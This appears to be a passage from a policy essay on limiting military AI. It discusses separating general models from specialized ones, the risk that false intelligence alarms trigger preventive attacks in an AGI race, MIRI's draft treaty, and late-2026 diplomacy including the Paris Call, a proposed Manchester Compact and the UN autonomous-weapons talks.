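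A cartel would not confine armies to specialized AI, because its main purpose is to separate military systems from civilian ones, and a general model with a military watermark would meet that purpose. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest requiring military AI to have decision paths that people can interpret. Language models would have trouble meeting that rule, but so would many specialized neural networks that detect vehicles.

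Recent events give some reason to doubt that buyers would push companies toward restraint. The Pentagon used its purchasing power to demand fewer restrictions from Anthropic, and punished the company when it refused. China's army can retrain DeepSeek's open-weight models without the company's permission, so a cartel that included DeepSeek would not bind the army.

### How a belief could start a war

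Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to a race for AGI. For such an attack to happen, leaders would have to be frightened enough to want to stop a rival's AI project by force, and they would have to conclude that attacking was better than waiting. Either judgment could rest on a mistaken belief about AGI. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

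Mueller describes three ways a state can prevent such an attack. It can protect its AI facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rival. These can conflict, because a state can't make its data centers as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. A limit on military AI would also reassure the rival if the rival believed the limit was real.

But with a limit in place, states could also suspect each other of breaking it. Suppose 10% of states cheat, and intelligence agencies flag 80% of the cheaters and 10% of the honest states. In 1,000 such cases, they would flag 80 cheaters and 90 honest states, so more than half of the alarms would be false.

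Now suppose leaders expect to lose 100 points if a cheating rival gains a decisive advantage, and 20 if they attack first and succeed. After an alarm, they would lose an average of 47 points by waiting, so they attack, even though the alarm is probably false. If they expected to lose only 10 points to a cheating rival, they would lose an average of about 5 by waiting, and they would do better to ask for an explanation. Exaggerated claims about AGI could therefore make an agreement more dangerous as well as harder to reach.

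Under MIRI's draft, states could use force against suspected attempts to build superintelligence, and other members would be asked not to retaliate. An executive council would review each attack. Its first members would be the United States and China, and its decisions would require consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself or a short-notice inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's own council vote to stop it. The American and Chinese governments would probably have to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, which raise false alarms.

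### Diplomacy up to December 2026

Major AI laws mostly exclude military uses. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, human rights and democracy does not cover national defense.

The United States and China agreed on one narrow point in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree without inspections, probably because neither saw much to gain from handing that decision to AI. If cheating gained a state only 2 points and the penalty were still 40, a 5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. The statement doesn't stop either country from using general models to analyze warnings of an attack or draft options for its leaders.

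MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests building up to a full treaty in stages, starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. General models are already very useful for the work this promise would cover, so it would be a harder test than the nuclear statement. It would also be hard to enforce, because investigators might trace an attack to a state but still be unable to tell whether AI had carried it out.

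On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

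Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. An army could comply with it and still use general agents, provided that people supervised them.

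The UN talks in Geneva come closest to regulating weapons themselves. On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that experts have two years to draft a text and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

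None of these initiatives would limit armed forces to specialized AI, and rules on autonomy could even ban specialized systems in some cases while allowing general ones. They might ban a drone that finds and strikes trucks on its own and can do nothing else, but allow a general model to choose the trucks as long as an officer approved each strike.
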